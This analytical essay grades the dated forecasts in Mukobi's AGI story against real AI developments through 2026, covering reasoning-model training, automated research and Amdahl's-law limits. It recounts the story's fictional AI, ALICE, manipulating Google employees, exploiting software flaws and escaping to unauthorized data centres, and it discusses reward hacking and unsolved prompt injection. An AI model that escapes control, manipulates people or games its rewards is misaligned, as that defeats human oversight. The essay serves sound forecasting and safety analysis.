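# Gabriel Mukobi's "Scale Was All We Needed, At First" checked as a forecast

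## The story and the forecasts it contains

Gabriel Mukobi's *Scale Was All We Needed, At First* is a short story about how artificial general intelligence (AGI) might arrive by January 2025. AGI means AI that does a wide range of cognitive tasks at least as well as people. Mukobi posted the story in December 2023 on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers publish and argue. Almost every event in it has a month, and most happen at real companies, so readers can compare the story with what OpenAI, Google and others did in the same months.

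At the time, Mukobi was a master's student in computer science at Stanford, where he led Stanford AI Alignment, a student group and research community he had founded. By the following spring he was a research fellow at the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, and had been accepted to a PhD program at Berkeley. His field was technical AI governance, research that makes advanced AI easier to regulate.

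### The plot

In January 2025, Doctor Browning, an AI expert, briefs Director Yarden, the head of a week-old federal institute for defence against superintelligence. Browning's team has written a 118-page report on the past year, and Yarden wants to hear it all in order.

The account begins with pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection. Browning thinks this gave the models of 2023 plenty of knowledge but little direction. In January 2024 a team at OpenAI supplies the direction with a system named QStar-2, and Google DeepMind soon makes a similar discovery, MuTokenZero. Both labs use reinforcement learning, in which the system tries something, gets a score, and training adjusts it towards whatever scores higher. Both also use a variant of Monte Carlo tree search, which chooses moves by exploring many branching continuations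 and favouring those that score well. DeepMind's AlphaGo used tree search to beat a top-ranked Go player in 2016.

In the story, the labs can now build language models called goal-optimizers, which can raise any number their makers give them, as long as it does not change too abruptly. A goal-optimizer works as an agent, using tools to carry out a task over many steps instead of giving one answer. OpenAI tries its agents on marketing and stock trading, DeepMind tries its own on science, and both labs find they need more data and computing power.

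Safety researchers inside the labs are uneasy because a system that pursues a score is prone to reward hacking, or earning a high score in a way its designers did not intend. Browning recalls a fear that the old problems of reward-driven AI were coming back. The researchers make some progress with sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's internal activity into parts that people can try to interpret, but not enough to detect deception by a very large model. In June the safety faction at OpenAI loses a power struggle, and many of its members resign. In July hackers steal QStar-2's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model and allow anyone who has them to run it. Browning suspects that online gossip about the reasons for the resignations attracted the hackers.

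DeepMind, meanwhile, uses its models for AI research. The story gives the effect as a research speed-up, which is how many times faster AI progresses with AI help than with human labour alone. The speed-up is two in August and in the dozens or perhaps hundreds by December. Then a DeepMind model manipulates Google employees, exploits unknown software flaws and escapes. It calls itself ALICE, and at the end of the story it is on the phone to President Biden with a list of demands.

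Yarden asks Browning whether scale was all it took. Browning says scale was enough at first, but ALICE is probably no longer an ordinary transformer, the design behind the language models of 2023. The title therefore refers to a claim with two stages. First, one new training method, applied to existing designs with more data and computing power, is enough to automate AI research. The automated research then finds whatever else is needed to build a superintelligence.

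### The date, and how far Mukobi stood behind the story

The story went up on 18 December 2023, the date given in an audio edition, so its breakthrough of January 2024 was a forecast about the following month. The list of Mukobi's posts on LessWrong dates the story to 14 February 2024. Mukobi explained in the comments that he had reposted it to his blog that February and turned the LessWrong version into a link, and that the edit somehow changed the date and returned the post to the front page. He thought it might be a bug.

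Mukobi introduced the story as "one way I expect we might get AGI by January 2025" and added that he expected most of its guesses to be wrong. In the comments, he wrote that one-year timelines did not feel the most likely to him. In his median case, the advances in the story would take longer, perhaps three years for all of them. That would run to about the end of 2026.

He also named the question he thought the timing depended on: what would it take to make AI research X times faster? At that speed, work that would take people 20 years takes 20/X years, which is ten years if X is two and one year if X is 20. This explains why the story can move so slowly in August and so fast in December. At a speed-up of 100, one month of research achieves more than eight years did at the old pace.

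In August 2024, with more than half of the story's year gone, Mukobi posted *Four Phases of AGI*, an essay that divides AGI into below-human, human-level, moderately superhuman and superintelligent systems. He put the chatbots of the day in the below-human phase. He also gave a timeline that he thought "could be possible" if investment and development continued at current rates and met no outside bottleneck: human-level AI from 2025 to 2028, moderately superhuman AI from 2028 to 2035, and superintelligence after that. In the story, Browning guesses that ALICE is smarter than every person who ever lived. The essay's timeline would put such a system in 2028 at the earliest, and more naturally after 2035.

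### The dated claims

The right-hand column of the table gives the earlier event in the story, if any, that leads to each claim.

| Date in the story | What happens | What comes first |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | OpenAI and then DeepMind find a way to train language models to pursue any numerical goal | Nothing |
| February–March 2024 | OpenAI's agents raise advertising click-through rates by 40% and out-trade every quantitative fund; DeepMind's agents get early results in genomics, chemistry and mathematical proof | The training method |
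| April 2024 | Microsoft and Google start to bend their terms of service to collect data, including YouTube videos, personal Outlook emails and Google Home conversations | The training method |
| Around spring 2024 | Researchers from EleutherAI, an open research group, learn to enlarge a trained model and go on training it, so that labs need not start afresh each time | Nothing |
| By summer 2024 | New data centres give the leading labs more computing power than they know how to use, with Google ahead | Nothing |
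| By mid-2024 | Sparse autoencoders work on models the size of GPT-3 but cannot detect deception in the largest ones | Nothing |
| Until June 2024 | The labs keep the breakthrough secret and the models off the open internet | The training method |
| June 2024 | OpenAI aims QStar-2.5 at automated AI research; a coup by safety staff fails, many quit, and a new alignment lab, Embedded Intent, appears | The training method |
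| July 2024 | Hackers with Russian support steal QStar-2's weights and design documents, which soon reach torrent sites; many more groups, some of them Chinese, join the race | The training method and, probably, the June resignations |
| August 2024 | DeepMind automates about half of its AI research and doubles its pace | The training method and the computing power |
| December 2024 | DeepMind's AI progress runs dozens, maybe hundreds, of times faster than human labour alone would allow | The August automation |
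| 26 December 2024 | Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief, announces that its most advanced model has escaped and is running in at least seven unauthorized Google data centres | The December speed-up |
| Late December 2024 to January 2025 | Frauds, threats, attacks on infrastructure and riots follow; an executive order sets up the defence institute | The escape |

Nine of the thirteen claims describe consequences of the January training method. Some of the nine could still come true without it, because companies have other reasons to collect data and employees have other reasons to resign. The theft of the model's weights could not, because the model would not exist without the method.

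### How the grades work

Each claim gets one of five grades:

- "On time": the event happened within three months of the story's date.
- "Late or altered": it happened by the end of 2025, or it happened in another form.
- "Did not happen": there was no such event by the end of 2025.
- "Untested": the claim depends on an earlier event that never came.
- "Cannot be told": there is no public evidence either way.

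The cut-off gives the story's forecasts about an extra year to come true. It is still stricter than Mukobi's median guess of three years, so a grade of "did not happen" counts against the story's timeline but not necessarily against what he believed. Events of 2026 can change how a claim looks in hindsight but do not change its grade.

A numerical score would be better than grades, but it would require probabilities, and Mukobi gave none. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives 80% to an event scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it does not. Browning often hedges ("we think", "my hunch"), but these are a character's doubts about what has happened and don't show how likely Mukobi thought the events were. A critic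 could treat every event as a prediction at 100% and score each miss as 1, although Mukobi had said he expected most of them not to happen. At 30%, the same miss would score 0.09, so the result would depend on the probability the critic chose.

Counting hits has a milder version of the same problem, because the total depends on how finely one divides the plot into claims. The June entry in the table, for example, could just as well be three claims.

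### What was already public

Much of the story's first half was already in the news on 18 December 2023, so getting those parts right is weak evidence of foresight.

QStar-2 takes its name from Q\*, a real OpenAI project. Reuters (2023), in *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster*, reported that staff researchers had written to the company's board about a discovery they thought could threaten humanity. One of its two sources said the new model could do mathematics at the level of grade-school pupils. Reuters had not seen the letter and could not verify the model's abilities, but it confirmed that OpenAI had an "AI scientist" team, which by one account was working on better reasoning and, eventually, on scientific research. Hetzner (2023), in *OpenAI staff reportedly warned the board about an AI breakthrough*, wrote in Fortune that such a system could be a first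 step towards AGI.

Outsiders had also guessed the method. *The real research behind the wild rumors about OpenAI's Q\* project* (2023), published in the newsletter Understanding AI on 7 December, eleven days before the story, described Q\* as probably an attempt to combine language models with AlphaGo-style search, ideally with reinforcement learning on top. One clue was that OpenAI had hired Noam Brown from Meta earlier that year. Brown had built the first AI to play poker at a superhuman level and had announced in June that he would try to make such methods "truly general". In Mukobi's story, Browning credits the discovery to Brown's team, and DeepMind makes a parallel discovery. *Possible OpenAI's Q\* breakthrough and DeepMind's AlphaGo-type systems plus LLMs*, a LessWrong post that followed the Reuters report, had already quoted Hassabis on plans to combine the strengths of AlphaGo with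 those of language models, and it suggested Monte Carlo tree search as a natural guess for Q\*.

The name, the team, the technique and the second lab were all available to Mukobi when he wrote. He added the date and the range of tasks the method could handle, and the range is the bolder forecast. Understanding AI had pointed out that a model can learn by playing against itself only if a computer can check its answers. In research that OpenAI published in May 2023, people still gave the feedback, on 800,000 separate steps of mathematical solutions. Mukobi's labs overcome this obstacle within weeks for any task whose results can be measured as a number. He therefore deserves some credit, though less than if he had written a year earlier, for any likeness between QStar-2 and o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model (a language model trained by reinforcement learning to write out long working before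 it answers).

The June power struggle resembles real events even more closely. In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, more than 700 employees threatened to leave, and Altman was back within days. Browning refers to "another coup attempt". The Superalignment team, part of which stays at OpenAI in the story, also existed. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced it that July, with Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike as its leaders. The team was given a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured to date and four years to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. It planned to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher, so automated research was already a declared aim of OpenAI. After that autumn, it was not hard to imagine safety staff leaving the company, as some did in 2024.

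Sparse autoencoders were newer. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* appeared in September 2023 and expressed hope that such methods might one day help guarantee that a model will not deceive. In October, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues applied the tool to a one-layer transformer in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023). According to Anthropic's summary of that work, they found more than 4,000 features in 512 artificial neurons. GPT-3 has 96 layers, so Mukobi made a real forecast, if a natural one, in predicting that the tool would scale to it by mid-2024.

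None of these reports would have helped as much in predicting the July theft, the size of the research speed-up or the escape, so correct forecasts of those would count for more.

### Why the chain is less likely than its links

Suppose that a story needs ten steps and that each has an 80% chance of happening, given that all the steps before it have happened. The chance of the whole story is the product of the ten:

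0.8 × 0.8 × … × 0.8 = 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107

If each of the ten steps has an 80% chance, given the ones before it, the chance of all ten happening is about 11%, even though each step looks likely on its own. The chance is already down to 51% after three steps and 33% after five. At 90% a step, the chance of all ten is 35%, and each step needs about 93% for even odds.

The 80% is an illustration, not an estimate of Mukobi's odds. Some of his later steps may be nearly certain once the earlier ones have happened. For example, a lab that has automated half of its research has a good chance of automating more. But the dates lower the odds, because each step has to happen on schedule and the schedule has almost no slack. A training method that arrived three months late would by itself push the escape into 2025.

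The product is also only the probability of this one route to AGI by January 2025. A failed step rules out the story as written, but the probability of AGI by that date was the sum over every route, including those nobody had written down. Mukobi was unsure whether AGI needed all the advances he described.

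## The training method and the scaling that followed

The chain starts with a training method that works by the end of January 2024. Browning describes it as a way to tune language models on any partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). A POMDP is the standard mathematical description of a task in which someone acts step by step, sees only part of the situation and collects rewards along the way. Examples include playing poker, running an advertising campaign and trading shares.

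### How the method works in the story

The starting point is a pretrained model, which can already propose plausible next steps for most tasks. Monte Carlo tree search adds a way to choose among them. The system tries a step, follows it to an outcome and credits the outcome's score to every step on the path. Then it has to decide where to look next. The usual rule is to take the step with the highest value of

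Q + λ √(ln N / n)

Here Q is the step's average score so far, n is the number of times the search has tried that step, and N is the number of times the search has reached this choice. The constant λ sets how strongly the search favours steps it has hardly tried. Suppose N is 100 and λ is 1. A step that averages 0.6 over 50 tries gets 0.90, while a step that averages 0.5 over 5 tries gets 1.46, so the search explores the second step next.

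Reinforcement learning then adjusts the model towards the steps that did best in the search. The adjusted model makes better proposals for the next search, and the cycle repeats. AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo, learned chess and Go this way without studying human games. Text is harder because a writer has far more possible next moves than a Go player. Browning mentions that both labs had to handle a "branch pruning problem" and adds that the details don't especially matter now, though outside the story they mattered a good deal.

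### OpenAI's o1

OpenAI announced o1 on 12 September 2024, more than seven months after the story's deadline. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), reinforcement learning taught the model to break hard steps into simpler ones, correct its mistakes and try a different approach when one wasn't working. On the 2024 AIME, an exam for the best high-school mathematicians in the United States, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt at each, compared with 12% for GPT-4o, OpenAI's previous flagship. o1-preview, the early version available to the public that day, solved about 45%.

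OpenAI also generated 1,000 answers to each problem and chose among them with a learned scoring function, which raised o1's result to 93%. This is a simple search over complete answers, but OpenAI did not report using tree search to train the model.

Mukobi was at least partly right about Noam Brown. Sequoia Capital, an investment firm, interviewed Brown and two other researchers on the o1 project. But other teams also contributed a lot to it. TechCrunch's *Inside OpenAI's quest to make AI do anything for you* traces OpenAI's reasoning models to MathGen, a group that had worked on competition mathematics since 2022. TechCrunch reported that after advances in 2023, OpenAI set up an "Agents" team under Daniel Selsam, whose work also contributed to o1.

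A method's release date gives only the latest time it could have started to work, and OpenAI may have had an early version of this method before Mukobi wrote the story. If so, Mukobi's date of January 2024 came after the first private success, though before the public could see any results.

The range of tasks is easier to judge. OpenAI's evidence for o1 came mostly from mathematics, programming and science questions, and its human raters did not prefer o1-preview to GPT-4o on some ordinary language tasks. A model that could pursue any numerical goal should not have been so uneven across tasks. The training method is therefore rated "late or altered", and the alteration matters at least as much as the delay.

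### How DeepSeek trained R1

OpenAI kept most of its training method private, but the Chinese company DeepSeek published its own in January 2025. DeepSeek's method is much simpler than Mukobi's. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes an experimental model, R1-Zero, that learned to reason without any human examples of reasoning. For each question, the model wrote 16 answers. A program then checked them, either by comparing the final result with the known solution or by running the model's code against tests. The model was rewarded for correct answers and for putting its working and answer in the right format.

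Training compares each answer with the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Ignoring format, if a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and 4 of the 16 answers are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct answer then has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely, with limits on how far a single update can move the model. Over 10,400 updates, R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also grew much longer as it came to check its work and try alternatives.

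If all 16 answers are wrong, they all get the same reward and the model learns nothing from the question. So the pretrained model must already succeed sometimes. Browning's condition that the number must not be "totally discontinuous" is a fair description of this limit, and Mukobi deserves credit for including it.

The other limit is that the method needs a trustworthy score. DeepSeek's researchers did not use learned reward models for reasoning tasks, because they had seen large-scale training lead to reward hacking against such models. The final R1 also had to be helpful and harmless in conversation, which no simple program can check, so they used learned rewards for that. They limited these to the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 updates, because using them for longer risked reward hacking. Almost any task can be scored, but few scores remain a good guide to the task once a model has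 trained hard on them. In Mukobi's story, the safety researchers worry about this problem, but the product teams hardly seem to run into it a few weeks into using the new method.

### What happened to tree search

DeepSeek's researchers also tried Monte Carlo tree search, and in January 2025 they listed it among their unsuccessful attempts. They divided answers into parts so that the search could explore one part at a time. A Go player chooses from at most 361 points, but a language model chooses each piece of text from a vocabulary of more than 100,000, and the possibilities multiply with every piece. When the researchers limited the number of branches, the model could get stuck on answers that were better than similar ones but not the best overall.

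The search also needed a value model, a second network that scores unfinished answers. AlphaGo improved because its value model kept improving, but DeepSeek could not reproduce this with text. Search could still help a trained model find better answers, but DeepSeek could not get the cycle of search and self-improvement, the core of QStar-2, to work. DeepSeek, a very capable lab, had given up on the pruning problem a year after the labs in Mukobi's story solved it.

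Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) have since made progress with *DeepSearch*, which put tree search back into the training of a small reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters. The model averaged 63% on a set of mathematics tests, the best result for its size, and the method used 5.7 times less computing time than training for longer. Searching on every example would have taken too much computing, so the researchers searched only on problems that the model solved less than a quarter of the time. This is good evidence that search can help, but it comes from a small model and questions with checkable answers.

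The closest match to the story's method came from Google DeepMind, before o1. *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems*, published on 25 July 2024, introduced AlphaProof, which combines a pretrained language model with AlphaZero's form of reinforcement learning. AlphaProof writes proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer checks every step.

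Hubert, Mehta and colleagues later gave the details in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (2025). The network has 3 billion parameters and first learned to predict text from about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of code and mathematics. It then trained on some 80 million formal problems, which another model had produced from about a million problems written in ordinary language. At each point in a proof, the network outputs possible next commands and an estimate of how many more steps the proof will need, and a tree search follows the promising lines. Each command lowers the score by one point, so shorter proofs score higher.

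At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems and a separate geometry system solved a fourth. Together they earned 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. AlphaProof needed two to three days for each of its three problems, while the human contestants had nine hours for all six.

AlphaProof closely resembles MuTokenZero, but it is limited to mathematics. The method is workable there because Lean immediately rejects invalid steps and reliably verifies finished proofs, whereas advertising and medicine have no equivalent way to check results.

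### Adverts, assistants and traders

In the story, OpenAI's marketing agents raise click-through rates (the share of people shown an advert who click on it) by 40% in February and March 2024. Meta happened to be running a real test of the idea in the same weeks, which Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues describe in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (2025). They started with pairs of past adverts that differed only in their text and trained a reward model to identify which text had drawn more clicks. They then used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write text that the reward model scored highly.

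From 16 February to 25 April 2024, Meta randomly gave nearly 35,000 American advertisers either this model or one trained only to imitate good adverts. Advertisers with the reward-trained model got a 6.7% higher click-through rate. An increase of that size would raise a 3% rate to 3.2%, while Mukobi's 40% increase would raise it to 4.2%.

The comparison is a little unfair to Mukobi because Meta's baseline was already an AI writing tool, advertisers could ignore the suggestions, and the model controlled only the text. An agent that also chose the pictures and the audience might have done better. Still, Meta had an enormous record of what people click on and optimized directly for clicks, and it got a sixth of the story's gain. The claim gets "late or altered" because the approach and the months were right, but the company was different and the effect was much smaller.

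Personal assistants arrived late. Rachel Metz (2024) reported for Bloomberg that o1-preview could not browse the web when it came out in September 2024. On the last day of that year, Simon Willison, a programmer who follows language models closely, wrote in *Things we learned about LLMs in 2024* that agents "still haven't really happened yet" (Willison, 2024). He thought the main obstacle was gullibility, since a model that treats whatever it reads as true is poorly suited to tasks such as booking travel. He had seen very little progress in preventing attacks that hide instructions in a web page or an email.

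The products followed within weeks. OpenAI released Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, in January 2025, and a more general ChatGPT agent that July. Programming agents spread faster, which fits the training method, since a computer can test code much more easily than it can test a holiday plan. These assistants were unreliable, but they were real products before the end of 2025, so the grade is again "late or altered".

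Browning says OpenAI's stock traders are better than those of any quantitative firm. No public record shows that OpenAI or any other lab built such a system, but the owner of one would have good reason to keep it secret, so the grade is "cannot be told". Still, a company that could reliably beat the market would probably not have needed to raise as much money from investors as OpenAI did.

### AlphaFold 3 and mathematical proof

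In the story, DeepMind's early scientific successes include "genomic sequencing with AlphaFold 3". A system of that name appeared on 8 May 2024, within three months of the story's date. DeepMind had previewed the next AlphaFold in October 2023, so the name was easy to guess.

*Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that predicts the shapes that proteins, DNA, RNA and small molecules take when they bind together, whereas sequencing reads the order of the letters in DNA. AlphaFold 3 is a diffusion model, which starts from randomly placed atoms and removes the noise until a structure is left, rather than a language model pursuing a score. Its task is closer to the "chemical analysis" that Browning also mentions. On a test of 428 structures, it predicted how small molecules attach to proteins far better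 than the standard software. The right grade for biology and chemistry is "late or altered", more for being altered than for being late.

The forecast about mathematical proof is better. AlphaProof's Olympiad result came less than four months after the end of March 2024, just too late to count as "on time", though it did come from a language model trained by reinforcement learning. A year later, Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, reported a gold-medal result for a general language model that worked in ordinary language instead of Lean. Mukobi's method would have been one of the best guesses in the story if he had confined it to mathematics and code.

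### The search for data

In April 2024, now that they have the new method, the fictional Microsoft and Google start bending their terms of service to collect more data. *How Tech Giants Cut Corners to Harvest Data for AI* (Metz et al., 2024), published in The New York Times that same month, described something very similar. OpenAI had transcribed more than a million hours of YouTube videos to train GPT-4, although some employees thought this might break YouTube's rules. Google had transcribed YouTube videos too, according to people who knew of the practice. That week, *OpenAI could be in a 'clear violation' of YouTube's terms of service* (Confino, 2024) reported that YouTube's chief executive had warned about any use of its videos to train Sora, OpenAI's video generator.

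The timing looks strikingly close because the reporting dates from April 2024, but the events it describes happened earlier. OpenAI had run short of good English text by late 2021. Google widened its privacy policy in July 2023, and its privacy staff said they had been told to release the new terms over a holiday weekend. Google replied that it had changed the wording for clarity and had not started training on additional types of data as a result.

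None of the five grades is a good fit for an event that came early. The closest for YouTube and the terms of service is "late or altered", though the forecast deserves little credit for foresight on either. The grade for personal Outlook emails and Google Home conversations is "cannot be told". Google denied training language models on people's documents without explicit permission, but its denial did not cover recordings from its speakers.

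Mukobi's story also wrongly has a new training method create the need for more data. Pretraining had already created that need, and the new method eased it. R1-Zero needed questions with known answers, and a model can generate as many attempts at each question as its owner can afford.

### Reused models and scarce computing power

The forecast about EleutherAI did well. In March 2024, researchers from EleutherAI, the Montreal institute Mila and elsewhere published a method for continuing to pretrain a finished model on new data. It involves raising the learning rate (the size of each training adjustment), lowering it again and mixing in some of the old data. For models of up to 10 billion parameters, this worked as well as retraining from scratch and used much less compute. Some of the same researchers had published an early version in August 2023, so the idea was already public.

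The researchers in Mukobi's story also learn to enlarge a trained model. The South Korean company Upstage had done this on a small scale in December 2023 by duplicating some of a model's layers. The whole claim is rated "on time", although the leading labs have not disclosed how much of each new model they build from the previous one.

The story's account of computing power is partly right. Outside estimates for 2024 put Google's stock of AI chips ahead of any other company's, and Google supplied Anthropic. Google had announced in November 2023 that Anthropic would use its new chips, so this was already news when Mukobi wrote, not a prediction. In October 2025 the two companies agreed on up to a million more chips. Google's lead and its supply to Anthropic are "on time".

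Browning also claims that by the summer of 2024 the labs had "more compute than they knew what to do with". This did not happen. In February 2025 Sam Altman said OpenAI had run out of graphics processors and had to stagger the release of its newest model. Reasoning models made the shortage worse because they use more computing power on every answer. By the end of 2024, as Willison noted, OpenAI offered its strongest version of o1 only to subscribers who paid $200 a month.

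The surplus matters for the rest of the plot because a lab with idle chips can run thousands of experiments as soon as it has automated researchers to design them, without taking chips away from training or paying customers.

### Was scale enough?

"Scale is all you need" was already a slogan in the field. Cade Metz and colleagues trace it to a January 2020 paper by Jared Kaplan and nine OpenAI researchers, who found that language models improve predictably with more data. Browning goes further, saying transformers were even more efficient than anyone had thought, so adding almost any kind of data "just worked".

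GPT-4.5, the model whose release Altman had to stagger, was the closest thing to a public test of scaling up pretraining alone. It was OpenAI's biggest model yet, and it had not been trained to reason at length. It had broader knowledge than GPT-4o and made fewer factual errors. But o3-mini, a much cheaper reasoning model, was far better at competition mathematics, and OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 from its developer API within five months. Larger pretraining runs still helped, but they were a very expensive way to improve at the kind of problem that automated research would require, because most of the internet text a model learns to predict has nothing to do with hard mathematics.

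Reinforcement learning was at first much cheaper than pretraining. DeepSeek spent about $6 million on R1's base model and another $294,000 on turning it into a reasoning model, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, so reinforcement learning added roughly 5% to the cost. It could not replace pretraining, however. When DeepSeek's researchers applied the same kind of training to a base model with 32 billion parameters instead of 671 billion, it reached only 47% on the 2024 AIME.

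The new method also improved with scale, which supported Mukobi's title up to a point. In *Learning to Reason with LLMs*, a talk at MIT, Brown described steady improvement from more reinforcement learning and from more computing power when answering. OpenAI's charts put computing power on a logarithmic scale, where each step to the right multiplies the amount. A straight line on such a chart means that if raising accuracy by ten points takes ten times as much computing power, raising it by twenty points takes a hundred times as much. Early gains need relatively little extra computing power because a lab starts from a small base. Later gains need new data centres, which take years to build, and Mukobi's fictional labs had only until December.

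## Automated research and the escaped model

Between August and December of the story's 2024, the automated share of DeepMind's research rises from 50% to 80%, then to 90% and beyond. Research goes from twice its ordinary pace to dozens or perhaps hundreds of times that pace. ALICE could not exist without this acceleration. If the speed-up grows exponentially from 2 to 50 times over four months, the lab makes about five years of ordinary progress, or about 14 years if it grows to 200 times.

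### The arithmetic of the speed-up

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that extra processors speed up only the part of a program that can use them. The formula that bears his name applies to any job in which one part gets faster and the rest does not:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here S is the speed-up of the whole job, p is the share of the original time spent on the automated part, and s is the speed-up of that part.

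| Share automated | Speed-up if that share runs 10 times faster | Speed-up if that share takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |

Browning's "twice as fast" is correct if the automated half takes no time, and nearly correct if it runs ten times faster. The December speed-up is much harder to reach. A speed-up of 50 requires the lab to automate at least 98% of the work, and a speed-up of 200 requires 99.5%, even if the automated part is instantaneous. Going from 90% to 99%, which Browning covers only with the words "even more", multiplies the maximum speed by ten, as much as going from 0% to 90%.

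If a lab spends a fifth of its time waiting for experiments to finish, replacing every researcher with an instantaneous one makes it at most five times faster. Browning answers that ideas were easy to produce and the lab only had to test many of them in parallel. Parallel testing works for small experiments if the lab has idle chips, which the real labs did not have, but it doesn't shorten a two-month training run.

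The formula assumes that the job stays the same, but a very good automated researcher might change the job. It could learn as much from smaller experiments, or write code that makes each one use less compute. The limit of five therefore applies only to doing the same research faster. Still, to reach a speed-up of 100, the lab would have to cut that waiting time at least twentyfold in a few months, while its models grew.

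### Measurements of AI's help with research

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, is the real system most like Browning's description. Gemini models generate changes to a program, automatic tests score each version, and the best versions become the starting point for the next round. AlphaEvolve found a way to recover 0.7% of Google's computing resources and a 23% speedup for a kernel (a small routine that runs on the chips) used in training Gemini, according to Chen and Jiang (2026), in *Lectures on AI for Mathematics*.

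DeepMind reported that the faster kernel cut Gemini's training time by 1%. By Amdahl's law, the kernel must have taken up only about 5% of that time. The saving is worth a lot of money to Google, and it came from an AI improving its own successor's training, but it is far short of a doubling.

In July 2025, METR, a research group that measures what AI agents can do, published a randomized trial of 16 experienced developers working on large open-source projects that they knew well (Becker, Rush and colleagues, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, 2025). The developers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly chose the ones on which the developers could use AI tools. The developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, but they took 19% longer with it. Afterwards, they still believed it had saved them 20% of their time.

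The trial was small, and its subjects were maintaining software they had worked on for years, which probably left less room for AI to help than a new project would. Its more lasting lesson is that people who use these tools every day can be wrong even about whether they are going faster, so a lab's impressions of its own speed-up are weak evidence.

METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Developers returning from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less, though both ranges of uncertainty included no effect. By then many developers were keeping tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to do them without AI. METR thought this made it underestimate the speedup, and in February 2026 it announced that it would change the design. The tools had probably started to help by the end of 2025, but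 far less than they do in the story in August 2024.

The share of Google's new code written by AI rose much faster, from 25% in October 2024 to 50% by the autumn of 2025 and later 75%, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written*. Human developers reviewed the code. Google's 50% can't be compared directly with Browning's 50% to show that Mukobi was a year early, because writing code is only one part of research, and a line that a programmer accepts from an AI may have saved only a few seconds.

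The contrast is plainest at Google DeepMind, the lab in the story. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published that October, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development. It also found that AI was automating some components of the research with people still involved. By then AI was writing more than 75% of the lab's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed repeated human guidance or contributions, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

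On 29 November 2026 Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief, described recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, as a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. Google had released four Gemini 4 models in five weeks. According to *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026), Kavukcuoglu was speaking to the Financial Times and did not claim that the process could run on its own.

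A lab can release models faster without improving them faster, so both statements could be true. Google's report deserves more weight because it is based on measurement. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that the lab's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and that Google attributed Argon's above-trend score to more computing power and organizational investment. Kavukcuoglu gave no number, and even a speed-up of 1.5, which he could fairly call a major factor, would be below the story's figure for August 2024.

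Other labs have reported more dramatic activity. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, reported the company's estimate that its agents did three days' work for every day worked by its human researchers. By Browning's reasoning, agents that do three quarters of the work should make a lab four times faster. OpenAI did not claim a speedup that large. Its *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, said that research has many potential bottlenecks and that overall progress probably would not keep pace with the company's measures of activity. OpenAI had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, and it hoped to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

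OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (2026), subtitled "The jagged frontier", followed in November. According to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), OpenAI's agents could finish, without human help, 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours, but they failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference (running finished models). This unevenness keeps S low in Amdahl's formula, since people still have to do the parts at which the agents fail.

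Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025. Even if coding really is eight times faster, a research project that used to spend 30% of its time on coding would go only 1.36 times faster if nothing else changed. Anthropic also wrote that full recursive self-improvement had not arrived.

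Both of the story's claims about the speed-up are therefore marked "did not happen". No lab had shown even a twofold speed-up by the end of 2025, let alone one of dozens of times, and Google had still not found a twofold speed-up at DeepMind ten months later.

### The return of reward hacking

The safety researchers in the story worry that reward hacking will return with the new training method. The best-known early example dates from 2016, when an OpenAI program playing a boat-racing game learned to circle a lagoon, hitting the same targets for points, instead of finishing the race. Similar behaviour did return once labs began to train reasoning models on automatically scored tasks.

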